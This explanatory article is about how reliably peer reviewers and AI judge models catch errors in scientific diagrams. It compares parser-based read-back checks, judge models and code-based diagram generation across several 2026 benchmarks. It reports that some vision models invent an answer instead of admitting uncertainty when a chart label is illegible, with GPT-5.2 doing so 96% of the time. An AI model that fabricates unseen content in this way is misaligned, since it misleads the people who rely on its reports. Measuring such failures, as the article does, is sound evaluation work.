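The real figures are probably worse, because some errors are much harder to find than others. A misspelled protein name, for example, is presumably easier to notice than a reversed arrow. Suppose a reviewer has an 80% chance of noticing each error in the easiest third and a 5% chance of noticing each of the others. The average detection rate is still 30%, but two reviewers would together miss more than 60% of the errors, because they tend to overlook the same ones. If all the errors were equally hard to find, they would miss 49%.

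By the same formula, if a polished look cut each reviewer's detection rate from 30% to 20%, the chance that two reviewers both miss an error would rise from 49% to 64%. That would be a serious effect, but two reviewers would miss nearly half of the errors even in plain figures.

Training doesn't seem to help reviewers much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines four randomised trials with 616 reviewers who received workshops, self-teaching packages, mentoring or feedback. The training had no measurable effect on the quality of their reports, though the results were inconsistent across trials and the estimate is imprecise.

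Errors in figures drawn by people were getting past peer reviewers and into leading journals well before image models existed. In *Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality*, Margalida and Colomer (2016) studied corrections that *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* published between 1993 and 2014. They reviewed 1,428 errors in detail, and 60% of the corrections were in a group of categories that includes figures, authors and references. The typical correction took 136 days to appear in *Science* and more than 230 in the other two journals.

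### Other reasons why reviewers miss wrong figures

Polish is only one of several possible explanations. Reviewers may also think that figures are someone else's responsibility, as one reviewer of the rat paper apparently did. In *A Comparision of the Quality of Data Graphs in Initial Submissions*, Sinha, Liu and Schriger (2006) looked for signs of this by comparing graphs in clinical trials submitted to the *BMJ* in 2001 with the published versions and reading the comments from reviewers and editors. The 62 published trials contained 41 graphs, most of them very simple, and the study found no evidence that reviewers or editors had tried to improve them. The graphs had few internal errors, though, so the study shows that reviewers left mediocre graphs alone, but not whether they would have caught false ones.

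Many reviewers may not know what their job includes. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites a survey in which 56% of reviewers said they lacked guidance on how to review. A reviewer who isn't told to check the figures can reasonably concentrate on the methods and results.

Reviewers also have little time. In the *BMJ* trial of training, they spent a little under two hours on a manuscript. The requests for single-panel biology figures described earlier each called for about 67 items. At 30 seconds per item, checking one such figure would take 34 minutes, and checking three would leave almost no time for the text. More time wouldn't help a reviewer who lacks the expertise, since a statistician can spend an hour on a signalling pathway without learning which way an arrow should point.

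Reviewers may also see schematic drawings as decoration. *May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?* (Borkiewicz, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 95 visualization researchers, practitioners and scientists, who applied strict standards to pictures they regarded as visualizations of data and tolerated more changes in those they regarded as illustrations. A pathway diagram looks like an illustration but contains dozens of checkable claims, so a reviewer with these habits could check it less carefully than a bar chart with only three.

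If reviewers skip figures because of time, duty or habit, rather than because polish reassures them, a wrong diagram should get through equally often whether it looks crude or polished. The published cases fit this prediction better. The rat and autism figures had gibberish labels, so anyone who read the labels would have known that something was wrong, however polished the drawing. One of the rat paper's reviewers did object to the figures, so their bright, professional style didn't reassure everyone.

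Polish could still reduce checking because of the same shortage of time. A reviewer with two hours has to choose what to examine. An untidy diagram draws attention because it has obvious things to correct, but if the diagram is tidy, the reviewer may go straight to the statistics. This seems the most likely way for a good-looking figure to reduce checking, and it doesn't require the reviewer to believe or trust the figure any more than usual. But this is a guess, because the experiments on belief and trust didn't give people several things to check and too little time.

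### When reviewers recognise an AI-made figure

A recognisable AI style could instead make reviewers more suspicious. Borkiewicz and colleagues showed their experts fifteen kinds of change to a three-dimensional scene with a teapot, such as new lighting, smoothing or an added object. The experts rated how acceptable each change would be if a human designer had made it, and then if an AI system had. They rated all fifteen lower for the AI. In their comments, they tended to assume that a human had intentions and understood the subject, while an AI might hallucinate.

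Every expert rated the human version first and the AI version second, so they knew they were comparing the two. Some may have lowered the second rating because they thought they were expected to give different ratings. A survey that told each expert about only one source would avoid this problem.

The suspicion was also weakest for the changes that most resemble errors in a technical diagram, where it would be most useful. The experts gave low ratings to altered shapes and to added or missing features whether a human or an AI had made them, so knowing that an AI was responsible added little to their disapproval. The gap between their ratings of human and AI changes was widest for changes they considered fairly harmless, such as a new camera position.

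The experts rated AI-enhanced images much lower for research papers (0.96 on a scale from 0 to 4) than for social media (2.21). They also considered disclosure (3.44) and expert validation (3.43) highly important. So a reviewer who knows that an AI drew a figure may well want it removed from the paper or checked by someone qualified.

A reviewer may want a figure checked and still not check it. The rat paper disclosed its use of Midjourney, and one reviewer treated that as a question for the publisher and did not address the anatomy. If a paper doesn't disclose how a figure was made and the drawing looks like any other journal figure, the reviewer has no particular reason to be suspicious of it.

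## Can software detect an error in a diagram?

Software can detect some errors in a diagram, but no method tested so far is accurate enough to approve a figure by itself. Reviewers rarely have half an hour to compare every arrow with the text, but a program could do this for every submission. One option is a read-back check, which turns the picture into a list of parts and relations and compares it with a list of what the picture should show. Another is to ask a judge model what is wrong with the picture. Both depend on an AI model that can identify where an arrow starts and ends, and current models often can't. Programs that detect AI-made images can't replace these checks, because they only estimate where a picture came from.

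### How a read-back check works

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SciFlow-Bench*, used a read-back check to score image models on 500 method figures from papers published in 2025. The check has four steps:

1. Software finds the boxes and other regions in the picture.
2. It reads the text, matches it to the shapes and removes duplicates.
3. An AI model lists the connections it can see, in a text language for diagrams called Mermaid.
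4. A program compares the result with a reference graph, which lists the parts and connections in the paper's original figure.

The first three steps make up the parser, and its later steps depend heavily on the labels. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the text reader, the parser found only 48% of the parts instead of 96%, and its F1 for relations fell from 0.64 to 0.24.

Suppose an image model draws the JAK-STAT pathway with three mistakes. It leaves out STAT docking on the receptor, reverses the "phosphorylates" arrow so that it runs from STAT to JAK, and invents an arrow from the cytokine straight to STAT. The picture then shows eight relations, of which six are right, and the reference also has eight. If the parser reads the picture perfectly, the result is

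$$\text{precision} = \frac{6}{8} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{6}{8} \qquad F_1 = 0.75$$

For an author, the list behind the score is more useful than the score, because it names the relations that need another look.

If the line from SOCS to JAK also ended in an arrowhead, only five relations would be right, and F1 should fall to 0.63. But *SciFlow-Bench*, like *DiagramEval*, ignores the type of a connection, so the score would stay at 0.75.

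*SciFlow-Bench* also uses *DiagramEval*'s rule that an arrow may skip steps, which would let both wrong arrows in the example pass. The invented arrow from the cytokine to STAT passes because the cytokine leads to STAT through the receptor and JAK. If the reference shows docking as an arrow from STAT to the receptor, the reversed arrow from STAT to JAK also passes, because STAT leads to JAK through the receptor. When parts form a loop, each one leads to all the others, so this rule can't catch a reversed arrow between them. This is less of a problem in method figures that run one way from input to output, but feedback loops are common in biology.

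### When the parser misreads the picture

Zhang and colleagues tested the parser by asking trained annotators to correct its graphs for 100 of the original figures. The parser's F1 was 0.91 for parts but only 0.71 for relations, where its precision was 0.69 and its recall was 0.77. These scores may overstate its accuracy, because the annotators started from the parser's output and were told to change as little as possible.

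At those rates, the parser would find about six of the eight JAK-STAT relations in a flawless drawing and report about three that aren't in the picture. The drawing's F1 would be about 0.73, slightly worse than the 0.75 a perfect parser would give the drawing with three mistakes. A low score can therefore mean a bad drawing or a bad reading, and someone has to look at the picture to find out which.

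Tidy drawings are easier for the parser to read. In a further test with 30 drawings from each source, its F1 for relations was 0.89 on Graphviz diagrams, 0.70 on those from Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) and 0.68 on those from Qwen-Image.

In *SciFigBench*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built another parser to annotate 4,352 method figures from AI conferences, and 20 people then corrected its output. The parser's F1 was 0.96 for text, but only 0.76 for the ends of arrows and 0.64 for the outlines of parts. When it found the end of an arrow, it told the head from the tail 92% of the time, but attached that end to the right part only 71% of the time. If mistakes at the two ends of an arrow were independent, only about half of the arrows would join the right pair of parts. Most of these mistakes probably occur in crowded figures, where an arrow often stops in the space between two boxes.

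### Why a score of 0.1 doesn't mean that 10% is correct

The scores that image models get in *SciFlow-Bench* look disastrous. The graph score, which runs from 0 to 1, is

$$S = 0.4 \times F_1(\text{parts}) + 0.6 \times F_1(\text{relations})$$

Gemini 3 Pro Image had the highest average, at 0.116. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write each diagram as Graphviz code, and those diagrams scored 0.091. The parser reads Graphviz drawings well, so misread arrows can't explain that low score.

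Under the formula, a score of 0.116 would mean an F1 of only 0.29 for parts, even if the whole score came from parts. So most of the parts in the drawings didn't match anything in the reference, and an arrow can't match if the parts at its ends don't. The parts probably didn't match because the models drew from a written description of the method, while the reference came from the authors' own figure. Two accurate diagrams of one method can divide it into different steps and name them differently.

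Two other results also suggest that the score measures more than correctness. Gemini's score fell from 0.116 to 0.051 when the request was a plain description of the method instead of a structured list of what to draw. The model also scored higher on complicated figures (0.135) than on easy ones (0.079). Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because complicated figures come with fuller descriptions. Human raters in the *Sivia* study, who compared the drawings with the papers instead of the original figures, found most of the required relations correct.

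The graph score may still be useful for ranking models. The older Stable Diffusion XL, which is much worse at diagrams, scored only 0.013. But the score doesn't measure the share of diagrams or arrows that are correct. Comparing a drawing with a list made for it should avoid most of the mismatch, because the names and level of detail will already agree.

Using the same parser on the drawing and the reference, as *SciFlow-Bench* does, can also hide errors. If the parser always misses dashed arrows, it will miss them in the reference too, and a drawing that omits them will not lose points.

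### Can AI models see which way an arrow points?

Wu and colleagues also turned their corrected annotations into 40,670 questions for AI models. In one task, a figure has a red box around one part and a blue box around another, and the model is tested on whether it can detect an arrow running directly from the red box to the blue one. About half of the correct answers are yes, so guessing would score about 50%. The best unaided model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 67.3%.

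| Model | Right when the arrow exists | Right when it doesn't | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 54.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-27B | 22.2% | 96.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-27B, with arrows highlighted by software | 52.3% | 87.9% | 70.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Qwen have similar overall scores, but they would make very different errors as checkers. GPT-5.5 did hardly better than chance on both real and invented arrows. Qwen almost always answered no, so it would rarely approve an invented arrow but would report 78% of the real ones as missing. On $d'$, which measures how well a checker tells real arrows from invented ones, GPT-5.5 scored about 0.3 and Qwen about 1.0. Qwen is therefore better at telling them apart than its overall score suggests, and highlighting the arrows raised its $d'$ to about 1.2.

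GPT-5.5 had particular trouble with reversed arrows. When the arrow ran from blue to red, the model answered correctly only 35.3% of the time, so it usually accepted an arrow that pointed the wrong way. That figure is probably based on about 20 questions, because the commercial models answered a sample of 2,000 questions across all the tasks.

The models did even worse when they had to follow several arrows in a row. The best scored 55.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen scored 50.2%. When Wu and colleagues instead had their uncorrected parser extract the connections and an ordinary program trace the paths, the score was 65.2%. This is a good argument for the read-back approach. Following connections is trivial for software once it has a list of them, so it makes sense to use the AI model only to read the picture.

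These scores may understate what current models can do. Wu and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or kept it to a minimum, and OpenAI has since released newer models than GPT-5.5. But the questions were easier than a real check in one way, because coloured boxes showed the model which two parts to compare. The questions also didn't cover what kind of relation an arrow stood for, so the scores don't measure how often a model would confuse a flat bar with an arrowhead.

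### Judge models that explain what is wrong

A judge model can check whether a picture matches the request without needing a complete list of relations. The judge in *GenExam* does this for each scoring point. In *SciGen-Verifier*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how well models make this check. They made SciGen-Verify, a set of 1,350 requests and drawings, and planted errors in some of them.

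The errors were planted in several ways. If a drawing existed as code, an AI model edited the code, for example to make the current bypass a resistor. For other pictures, a model described a mistake that a student might make, and an image editor added it. Sometimes the drawing stayed the same and the request changed, so that a correct parallel circuit became a wrong answer to a request for a series circuit. Another model drafted the verdicts and explanations, and two graduate students in the subject had to approve each sample.

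The judge must decide whether the drawing is right, explain the verdict and, if the drawing is wrong, give a correction. An explanation counts only if the verdict is right, and a correction counts only if both the verdict and the explanation are right.

| Judge model | Verdict | Explanation | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciGen-Verifier-8B | 86.3% | 81.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 86.0% | 84.5% | 64.8% |
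| GLM-5.3-Flash | 82.3% | 79.5% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9% | 77.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 75.7% | 72.8% | 53.6% |
| OmniVerifier-7B | 58.7% | 46.0% | 9.4% |

Chen and colleagues trained a small model, SciGen-Verifier-8B, to detect errors in diagrams, and its verdicts were as accurate as those of the best large model. OmniVerifier-7B, which other researchers trained to check generated images in general, did badly, so training on everyday pictures doesn't seem to carry over to scientific ones.

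The correction percentages cover only the faulty drawings, so they aren't directly comparable with the other columns. Even Qwen3.8-Max failed to detect, explain and correct the error in about 35% of those drawings.

The small model's result may somewhat overstate its ability to detect errors. It trained on 48,311 examples from the same kinds of sources as the test, with errors planted by the same methods. Chen and colleagues put no source problem in both the training and test sets, so the model can't have memorised the answers, but it may have learned what a planted error looks like. The mistakes that image models make by themselves could look quite different. The small model did best on pictures of established scientific facts (94%) and worst on following detailed instructions (76%), where Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-6-Astra both beat it.

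Chen and colleagues tested whether a judge's feedback improves drawings. They had an image model called Wan2.6 draw *GenExam* tasks and gave each drawing to a judge. If the judge rejected it, Wan2.6 either edited the drawing or started again, for up to ten steps. The average relaxed score rose from 58.7 to 63.5 with SciGen-Verifier-8B as the judge, and from 59.4 to 64.9 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

That gain is small for so much redrawing. A relaxed score of about 63 is close to that of GPT-Image-1, which got only 13% of *GenExam* drawings completely right. The average also fell after the first round of corrections with all four of the judges tested, by up to 3.6 points, perhaps because Wan2.6 damaged other parts of the drawing while fixing one. The experiment had no run without a judge, so some of the improvement might have come from trying again.

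### Finding a contradiction in a whole paper

A judge in SciGen-Verify gets one drawing and one request. A journal would want software that checks a whole paper for figures that contradict the text, which is much harder.

Human reviewers do notice some of these contradictions. Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025) found in *PRISMM-Bench* that reviewers had reported at least one mismatch between text, figures, tables or equations in 17% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large AI conference. Because the researchers had seen in an earlier search that authors usually corrected such mismatches after the reviews, they collected examples from rejected or withdrawn papers whose authors hadn't replied, and confirmed 384 mismatches by hand.

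Selch and colleagues turned these mismatches into multiple-choice questions with four options. The 21 AI models they tested scored between 27.8% and 53.9%, even though the models were told that something was wrong. In a pilot version, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right description of the mismatch 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper, because the wording and length of the options gave the answer away. Rewriting the options in a uniform format reduced this to 34.0%.

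In *When Figures Disagree with Text*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to each review 31 of the papers, with no hint that the papers contained errors. In one paper, according to the caption, the third of three setups received text, but the diagram showed a photograph going into it. The models wrote 1,445 reviews. About 61% mentioned the flawed figure or table and 26% raised some concern about it, but only 3.3% identified the contradiction.

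Even the 3.3% is probably too high. Two AI models graded the reviews, and when two of the researchers checked 19 of the accepted ones without seeing the grades, only ten were confirmed by both. Most of the successes came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which identified the contradiction in 15.3% of its reviews, compared with 0.8% for the other five models.

A model's mention of a figure is poor evidence that the model has checked it. When a flawed figure had a sound one of the same kind nearby, the models mentioned the flawed one 57.9% of the time and the sound one 53.6%, a difference that could easily be chance.

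In a later run, Zhang and colleagues changed what they told the models, with 186 reviews for each version:

| What the models received | Reviews that identified the contradiction |
| --- | --- |
| The paper and a neutral request | 4.3% |
| An added instruction to look for contradictions | 7.0% |
| The name of the flawed figure, without saying it was flawed | 20.4% |
| Both the instruction and the name | 17.2% |
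| A shortlist of three figures that the model chose itself | 4.8% |

Naming the figure was the only change that clearly helped. The shortlist did not clearly help, partly because the models chose the figures most central to the paper, which included the flawed one only 34% of the time.

A journal could use this without knowing which figure is wrong, because software could ask about each figure separately. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested that, and it might produce many complaints. Naming the figure raised the share of reviews that questioned it from 20% to 82%, but most of those reviews questioned it for a reason other than the actual error. Some of these other complaints may have been fair, but an editor would still have to read them all.

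The software also needs the picture, not just the text of the paper. In 20 of the papers, the evidence of the contradiction was only in the drawing. Models that received only the text found none of these contradictions in 120 reviews. When they received the pages as images and were told which figure to check, they found 15.8%.

### False alarms and missed errors

How useful a judge is depends on how many of the drawings are wrong to begin with. If $w$ is the share of drawings that are wrong, $s$ is the share of wrong drawings the judge rejects, and $r$ is the share of correct drawings it rejects by mistake, then

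$$\text{share of rejections that are justified} = \frac{w\,s}{w\,s + (1-w)\,r}$$

Suppose a judge is right 86% of the time on both correct and faulty drawings, roughly the best result on SciGen-Verify. If a quarter of the drawings are wrong, as with GPT-Image-2 on *GenExam*, the judge rejects 32 out of 100, and about a third of those rejections are false alarms. Among the drawings it passes, the share with errors falls from 25% to 5%. If only 5% of the drawings are wrong, about three quarters of the rejections are false alarms, and people may soon start ignoring them.

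By contrast, nearly all AI-made versions of dense journal figures probably have at least one error, so a judge could be right almost every time by rejecting every figure. But people who make these figures need to know which of the 67 items is wrong, and judges are worse at finding the error than at deciding whether there is one.

False criticisms are common enough to matter in reviews of whole papers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, 84% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 82% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's. The rate was 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. The criticisms covered every aspect of the papers, so the rates for figures alone could be higher or lower.

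About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made, and 82% of those were correct. Kim and colleagues attribute most of the incorrect criticisms to the models not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of material in long papers and supplementary files, or exaggerating minor problems. Not knowing these conventions would be a particular problem with diagrams, because a symbol can mean different things in different fields.

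Some errors go undetected because a model makes up what it can't see. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred single labels in charts so that nobody could work out the text, then asked eight models about them. (Their benchmark, SciFigBench, is unrelated to the arrow test of the same name.) GPT-5.2 made up an answer 96% of the time. For example, it answered "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the chart, when the blurred label was "Academic Funding". Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71% of cases, and no other model did so in more than 19%.

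GPT-5.2 and Gemini were almost equally good at describing clear charts, so a model's accuracy on clear images doesn't predict how it will handle an illegible one. The test used only bar, line and pie charts, but guessing at illegible content would be worse in a pathway diagram. If the label next to JAK is smeared and unreadable, a model that knows the pathway may report it as "SOCS1", and the read-back check will then miss the error.

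Captions can similarly mislead a judge. Oamen and colleagues added two or three false claims to chart captions and asked models to describe the charts. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the picture instead of the caption for 89% of the claims, while Phi-4, a much weaker model, did so for only 5%. It therefore seems safer to have the model list what is in the picture before it sees the caption or the intended relations.

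### When the generator and the judge share a mistake

A second model is most useful as a judge when it makes different mistakes from the image model. Suppose the image model gets 10% of relations wrong, and the judge has a one-in-five chance of missing each error, whatever the cause. Then about 2% of all relations are undetected errors. Now suppose the image model's error rate is still 10%, but half of its errors come from a mistake about the biology that the judge also makes, so the judge misses all of them. If it still misses a fifth of the rest, about 6% of all relations are undetected errors, three times as many.

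For example, a language model that has wrongly learned that SOCS5 blocks JAK directly, as SOCS1 and SOCS3 do, might plan a figure showing this, which an image generator then draws faithfully. If the same language model checks the figure, it is unlikely to flag the error, because the figure matches what it learned. But if the plan is right and the generator draws an arrowhead where the flat bar should be, even the model that wrote the plan could detect the error, provided that it can distinguish the two symbols in the image. A model that draws a false claim can sometimes also identify it as false. In the test by Ye and colleagues, GPT-Image-2 drew most of the false claims but identified all of them as false when asked.

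Using a judge from another company should help, but the models may still have a lot in common. Kim and colleagues compared criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers and found that pairs of criticisms from two AI models made the same point about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs from two humans. The three AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the same instructions and a limit of five criticisms each, which probably steered them towards the same major issues, and many of the shared points must have been correct. The overlap makes agreement between two AI judges weaker evidence than agreement between two people, though it doesn't prove that the models share false beliefs.

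Comparing the drawing with an outside source avoids part of the problem. If the reference list comes from KEGG or another database, its accuracy doesn't depend on what either model learned about SOCS5. But the model that reads the picture may still report the expected relation instead of the one drawn, such as a flat bar between SOCS and JAK where the drawing has an arrowhead. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

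## Is a diagram easier to check when the model writes it as code?

A diagram is much easier to check when the model writes it as code, because the code lists the parts and relations that software would otherwise have to read from a picture. The model can write in a language such as Graphviz, TikZ, SVG or Mermaid, or produce a file for draw.io, a free diagram editor, and an ordinary program then draws the picture. In the main comparisons so far, systems that start from code also draw somewhat more accurately than image models, at least when a diagram is mostly boxes, lines and symbols. These systems still get facts wrong, and code is poorly suited to drawing things like a heart or a rat.

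### The JAK-STAT pathway in Graphviz

The eight JAK-STAT relations fit into ten lines of Graphviz:

```
digraph {
  Cytokine -> Receptor  [label="binds"]
  Receptor -> JAK       [label="activates"]
  JAK -> Receptor       [label="phosphorylates"]
  STAT -> Receptor      [label="docks on"]
  JAK -> STAT           [label="phosphorylates"]
  STAT -> Dimer         [label="forms"]
  Dimer -> Genes        [label="enters nucleus and switches on"]
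  SOCS -> JAK           [label="inhibits", arrowhead=tee]
}
```

A biologist who has never seen Graphviz can check these lines against a textbook. A script can check them against a claim list, which is a written list of everything the diagram should assert, with a source for each item. The script records where each arrow starts, what it means and where it ends. If $C$ is the set of relations in the claim list and $D$ is the set in the code, then

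$$\text{missing} = C \setminus D \qquad \text{unsupported} = D \setminus C$$

where $C \setminus D$ means everything in $C$ that isn't in $D$.

The faulty drawing from the read-back example left out STAT docking on the receptor, reversed the arrow from JAK to STAT and added a false arrow from the cytokine to STAT. If it were written as Graphviz code, the script would report "STAT docks on receptor" and "JAK phosphorylates STAT" as missing, and the reversed and added arrows as unsupported. The script wouldn't misread any arrows, unlike the parsers that work from pictures.

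The script needs consistent names, or it will treat "Janus kinase" and "JAK" as different proteins. It also has to check the arrowhead on each line. If the model wrote the label "inhibits" but left out `arrowhead=tee`, a script that compared only labels would pass a line with an activation arrowhead.

Connections are easier to check in some formats than in others. Mermaid and Graphviz name both ends of each connection, and draw.io does too if the arrow is attached to its shapes. TikZ and SVG arrows don't always record what they join.

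### Code and pixels on science problems

*Scientific Image Synthesis* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on SciGenBench, a set of about 1,400 science problems. The task was to draw the situation in each problem without giving away the answer. Image models drew it directly. In ImgCoder, the researchers' code-based system, a language model planned the content, layout and labels, then wrote Python code to draw the diagram with the Matplotlib plotting library. If the code didn't run after three retries, ImgCoder returned a blank image.

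Lin and colleagues scored each drawing by having Gemini 3 Flash look at it and answer questions about facts the drawing should show, such as a length or an angle. A drawing passed only if every answer was right. They had already discarded questions that another model consistently answered correctly without a picture.

| System | Output | Drawings that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImgCoder with Gemini 3 Pro | Code | 77.9% |
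| ImgCoder with Gemini 3 Flash | Code | 76.9% |
| Nano Banana Pro | Pixels | 73.4% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | Pixels | 63.5% |
| ImgCoder with Qwen3 | Code | 56.4% |
| Qwen-Image | Pixels | 38.9% |

The fairest comparison is between ImgCoder with Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro, which Google built on the same language model. ImgCoder scores only 4.5 points higher. Its lead is 17.5 points in the Qwen pair, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from running code, not from access to private training data. But Qwen3 is a separate language model, so the gain may instead come from Qwen3 interpreting the problems more accurately than Qwen-Image does. The test also leaves out GPT-Image-2, which beat Nano Banana Pro by about four points on *GenExam*, so code may have little or no lead over the best image models.

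The advantage depends on the subject. ImgCoder with Gemini 3 Pro beat Nano Banana Pro by 75% to 63% in physics and by 73% to 61% on general types such as plots, tables and flowcharts. In chemistry the gap was only four points. (Its overall rate of 77.9% is higher than its rate in any single subject, so the overall scores must include drawings that the breakdown by subject leaves out.)

In biology, ImgCoder with Gemini 3 Flash passed 80.4% of the time and the image model Nano Banana Pro 74.5%. These percentages fit a set of 51 drawings, which would mean 41 passes against 38, a difference too small to show which does better. The pass rates therefore don't support Lin and colleagues' claim that biology favours image models, though a judge model rated Nano Banana Pro slightly higher for quality.

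In one example, Nano Banana Pro plotted $y = x \ln x$ as a smooth, plausible curve that crossed the axis and turned in the wrong places. The code's curve was right because code calculates each point. For a problem about a spring, Nano Banana Pro drew a textured spring and a hand, while the code produced a flat schematic. Lin and colleagues found that the best image models had mostly stopped garbling text and miscounting objects, but still had trouble with exact geometry and dense tables.

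As with *GenExam*, a drawing can pass and still contain something that nobody asked about, such as an extra force arrow.

### How PaperBananaBench scores a diagram

Method figures in research papers are harder than plots to draw with code, because they often mix boxes and arrows with icons and small pictures. *PaperBanana* (Zhu, Meng et al., 2026) describes a system that draws them as pixel images. Language models find similar published figures, write a detailed description and adjust its style. Then, for three rounds, an image model draws the figure, and a critic model compares it with the paper and revises the description.

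Their benchmark, PaperBananaBench, has 292 method diagrams from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. A judge model compares each generated diagram with the authors' own figure on faithfulness, readability, conciseness and aesthetics. The generated diagram gets 100 points for a win, 50 for a tie and 0 for a loss. To win overall, it must win on faithfulness or readability without losing on the other. If those two criteria don't produce a winner, conciseness and aesthetics decide in the same way. The final score is

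$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{number of diagrams}}$$

A system that did as well as the authors would score 50. A system could score 37.5 by winning 37.5% of the comparisons and losing the rest, or by winning 25% and tying another 25%. The score doesn't measure what share of the diagrams, or of the arrows in them, were correct.

A high overall score can also hide a weakness in accuracy. In the original test, PaperBanana scored 60.2 overall, which suggests that its diagrams beat the ones in the papers. But its faithfulness score was 45.8, below that of the papers' diagrams and only 2.8 points above Nano Banana Pro's alone. The largest improvement was in conciseness, where PaperBanana scored 80.7.

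### Starting from an editable diagram

Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) tested a system called AutoIllustrate in *The Agentic Scientist*. A language model plans the panels of a figure, and other models write each panel as a draw.io diagram, with a Python program to calculate positions and check for overlaps. A vision model then compares each panel with the source text and sends faulty ones back for repair. Once the panels pass, an image model restyles the whole figure. After a final check, AutoIllustrate returns the best restyled version, or the plain draw.io picture if none is acceptable.

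These are the scores on PaperBananaBench with GPT-6-Astra as the judge:

| | AutoIllustrate | AutoIllustrate without checks | PaperBanana with Gemini and Nano Banana Pro | PaperBanana with Claude and GPT-Image-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | 32.0 | 25.2 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| Readability | 47.8 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 49.1 |
| Conciseness | 37.2 | 37.5 | 55.3 | 15.4 |
| Aesthetics | 83.4 | 82.7 | 71.6 | 77.6 |
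| Overall | 37.5 | 31.8 | 25.0 | 18.3 |

AutoIllustrate beat the better PaperBanana version by 12.5 points overall, mainly because its diagrams were more faithful. Better models probably don't explain the result, since the second version of PaperBanana used much the same ones and did worse. But about half of the gain in faithfulness disappeared when Lange and colleagues removed the checks, so starting from an editable diagram explains only part of that gain. Even with the checks, the authors' own figures were usually more faithful.

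AutoIllustrate also generally costs more per figure than PaperBanana and takes longer. Leaving out the checks roughly halves the time.

### The choice of judge

With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, PaperBanana with Claude and GPT-Image-2, which GPT-6-Astra had ranked last, came first with 56.5, and AutoIllustrate scored 50.0. Lange and colleagues attribute the change in ranking to small faults, such as disconnected arrows, that Gemini overlooked. In one figure, a line carrying visual features stopped above a label instead of entering the network it should feed. GPT-6-Astra rejected the figure because of the missing connection, while Gemini found no serious error.

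GPT-6-Astra was right about that figure, but one example doesn't show that it is the better judge overall. In Chen and colleagues' test of error detection, it gave the right verdict less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Zhu and colleagues found that PaperBanana's most common errors were wrong arrow directions and misplaced endpoints, and that critic models often missed them, which fits the explanation that Gemini missed such errors here. To settle this, people would have to check the arrows in a sample of these figures, which Lange and colleagues don't report doing. Zhu and colleagues' original judge, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed only moderately with human ratings of faithfulness on 50 diagrams (a rank correlation of 0.43).

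PaperBanana's score also varies a lot between studies. *CRAFTER* (2026), which describes a rival system, tested it on the same benchmark. All four results below are for versions that used Nano Banana Pro to draw:

| Study | Judge | PaperBanana's overall score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 60.2 |
| Lange and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7 |
| *CRAFTER* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 |
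| Lange and colleagues | GPT-6-Astra | 25.0 |

The two middle scores differ by more than ten points even though both studies used the same judge. PaperBananaBench scores are therefore comparable only within a single study, so AutoIllustrate's 37.5 can't be compared with PaperBanana's original 60.2.

### Systems that mix code and images

Other systems try to combine the editable structure of code with the richer look of an image model. *SciFig* plans the figure in text and then writes the layout, including the arrows, as a draw.io file. An image model draws only the parts that benefit from a picture, such as a heatmap, and the rest are text boxes. A vision model suggests corrections over four rounds, and the author can also edit the file directly. A script can list the arrows between parts, but a person still has to check anything inside an embedded picture by eye.

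In a blind study, 60 people made 10,000 comparisons between pairs of figures for the same paper. Figures from *SciFig* won 81% of their comparisons, those from Nano Banana Pro 75%, those from PaperBanana 71% and the authors' own figures 54%. The raters were supposed to consider technical accuracy as well as clarity, but each made about 167 comparisons on average, so they are unlikely to have traced every arrow. The study shows that people liked the generated figures, but it doesn't establish that those figures were more accurate than the authors' own.

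*SciFig* takes about ten minutes per figure and costs about $1.20, although that price seems to include the automatic scoring used in the study. Both amounts are small for a researcher who would otherwise spend an afternoon on the figure.

The system in *CRAFTER* draws the whole figure as pixels and keeps its corrections in a structured plan, so that a new instruction replaces an old one instead of contradicting it. With the same image model, it scored 50.3 on PaperBananaBench, compared with 33.7 for PaperBanana. Replacing the structured corrections with free text lowered its score by 8.9 points. A structured plan can therefore improve a diagram considerably even when the model draws it as pixels.

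A second program, CraftEditor, converts the finished picture into an editable SVG file. It separates the graphics from the text, rebuilds the layout, and uses a vision model and ordinary programs to look for misplaced arrow ends, overlaps and missing parts. Three judge models gave 80 of these conversions an average score of 8.0 out of 10, and 7.8 for the arrows. These scores measure how closely the SVG matches the picture. The SVG is easier to correct, but even a perfect conversion would keep the picture's errors, such as showing SOCS activating JAK.

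### Problems that code doesn't solve

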